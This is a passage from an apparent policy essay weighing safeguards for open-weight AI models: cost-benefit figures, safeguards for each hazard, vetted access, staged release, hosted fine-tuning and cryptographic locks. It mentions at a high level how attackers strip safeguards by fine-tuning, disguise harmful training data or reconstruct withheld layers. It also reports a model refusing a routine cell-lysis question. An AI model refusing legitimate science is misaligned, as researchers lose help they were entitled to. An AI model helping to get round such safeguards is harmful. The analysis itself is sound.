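| Expert harm of $2 billion, half of attackers use a substitute | $0.1 million loss | $1.2 million gain |

If no attackers switch, the top tier breaks even when expected expert harm is about $952 million. That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the tier stops 5% of the harm. If it stopped only 2%, its costs would exceed its benefits by $7.6 million even with $2 billion in expected expert harm. If it stops no experts, no amount of expert harm can justify it. An enormous harm can outweigh almost any cost to users, as people who favour worst-case design rightly argue, but only if the safeguard has some real chance of preventing that harm.

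The low tier has a much smaller margin. It is worth at most $180 per project, even if it keeps working. If somebody publishes a copy with the safeguard removed, and the safeguard stops no novices from then on, the low tier loses money once that copy has been available for more than 44% of the period.

Nobody has good values for any of these inputs. Most private fine-tuning leaves no public record, so even the number of projects is a guess. Researchers haven't measured the cost per project on realistic work such as vaccine research, or the share of real attackers that a safeguard stops. Estimates of a rare disaster could easily differ by a factor of a thousand. The number of attackers who would use a substitute is also unknown, and depends on which models other developers release.

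The example also leaves out legitimate users' option to switch models. If a project could move to an equally good unprotected model for $1,000, it wouldn't pay $5,000 to stay, and the top tier would cost at most $10 million in total. But attackers could also use the unprotected model, so a good substitute reduces both the safeguard's cost and its benefit.

### Different safeguards for different hazards

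A developer can design against a different tier of attacker for each hazard. Bengio and colleagues also recommend different research for different hazards. In biology, their priorities include filtering training data, removing dangerous knowledge durably and screening DNA orders. In cybersecurity, they place more emphasis on tools that favour defenders and on faster repairs. That makes sense because it is unclear whether developers can separate offensive skills from defensive ones.

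Sexual images of children are a better candidate for a high-tier safeguard. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to train a model to produce them, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making them. Bengio and colleagues call for data filters and for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The developer would still have to define the target narrowly, because the filter for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which removed explicit images, also removed many ordinary pictures of people.

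Suppose that only 200 of the 10,000 projects in the example involve biology, all the harm is biological, and the top-tier safeguard does not affect other projects. Its total cost then falls from $50 million to $1 million, and it gains $1.9 million even if expert harm is only $10 million. No current method is known to be this selective, although data filtering comes closest.

The safeguards would still hinder a few users, especially the smallest. A large drug company has the papers and engineers to train missing knowledge back into a model, but a gene-therapy start-up with five employees may not. The developer could offer such groups a less restricted version.

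### Vetted access

Under vetted access, everyone can use a restricted model, and people whose identity and work the developer has checked can use a less restricted one. Several such programmes are running in 2026, and they cover closed models. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity tasks. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer of these blocks. In November, the company also opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

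OpenAI has similar programmes for GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model. In May, it offered access to vetted developers and US government partners working on defence against biological threats (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, 2026). In October, it added sponsored access for eligible university laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, 2026). The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a newer version, lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards.

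Restrictions on closed models can block routine science. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes asking models about using saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to break open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Four leading open-weight models answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best answers 85%. One of those answers cost five cents. This was one question with one grader, but it shows why a biologist might prefer an open-weight model even to a more capable closed one.

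The developer of a closed model can at least correct such mistakes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Anthropic still barred virology and toxicology, so a vaccine group would have gained little. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a less restricted version but can't tighten the safeguards on copies people already have.

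To get vetted access, small users have to apply, prove who they are and wait for a decision that may go against them. A university laboratory may qualify for help that a hobbyist or a self-employed security researcher can't get, and programmes for US agencies exclude laboratories abroad. Successful applicants still don't get the weights, so vetted access doesn't help a clinic that must keep patient notes on its own computers.

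A developer could instead give unrestricted weights to vetted groups, an option that NTIA mentions, but a single leak would make the weights public. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights soon spread online. Kapoor and colleagues cite this release as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

### Staged release and fine-tuning services

In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access first, widens the group over time and publishes the weights last. Casper and colleagues see this as a chance to discover unexpected uses and adjust the safeguards while the developer can still withdraw the model. The early stages would also be a good time to measure how much the safeguards burden harmless users. If the testers' training runs kept collapsing, the developer could fix the safeguard before thousands of people depended on the model.

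A staged release delays public access to a model. NTIA cites research suggesting that the studies between stages can take weeks, months or years. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A six-month trial would add to that gap, and the model could be out of date before most people could download it. Developers would probably choose large customers and well-known laboratories as testers, and hobbyists and small clinics would wait the longest.

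Between the stages, a developer can split the model, running some layers on the user's machine and the rest on its own server, so that an attacker lacks part of the weights. But the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Casper and colleagues add that attackers may be able to reconstruct the layers on the server, and that nobody knows how hard this would be for a large model.

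The developer can also keep the weights and fine-tune the model for its customers. Customers upload their examples, and the developer can inspect them, train the model and test the result before anyone uses it. The model then doesn't need a safeguard that resists all training, so a vaccine group could train it as easily as an insurer could, provided the developer approved the data. A small company also doesn't need to buy chips or hire an engineer.

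Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that these services tended to cost more than fine-tuning an open model and to allow fewer methods. The customer also has to send its data to the developer, which many medical groups can't do, and loses the model if the service closes. Inspection isn't fully reliable either. Casper and colleagues cite research on attackers who disguise harmful training data, and call detecting it an unsolved problem.

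### Hardware and cryptographic locks

Rosati and colleagues suggest that security against skilled attackers may have to come from outside the training process. One possibility is to make a model run only on approved chips. Casper and colleagues warn that the specialized hardware could be too expensive for developers with few resources. Hobbyists would be even worse off, because they would probably have to replace a computer that runs today's small open models well.

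Another possibility is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer would publish an encrypted model, and only the developer could encrypt prompts for it. Users could run the model on their own machines but would first have to send each prompt to the developer, which could refuse harmful ones. Existing systems can practically handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Even a small language model with eight billion weights is about a hundred times too large.

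Casper and colleagues don't count split, locked or encrypted models as open-weight in the usual sense, because users can't run the full model on their own. An insurer that downloaded an encrypted model would still need the developer's server to draft every letter, and it couldn't use the model if the developer shut that server down.
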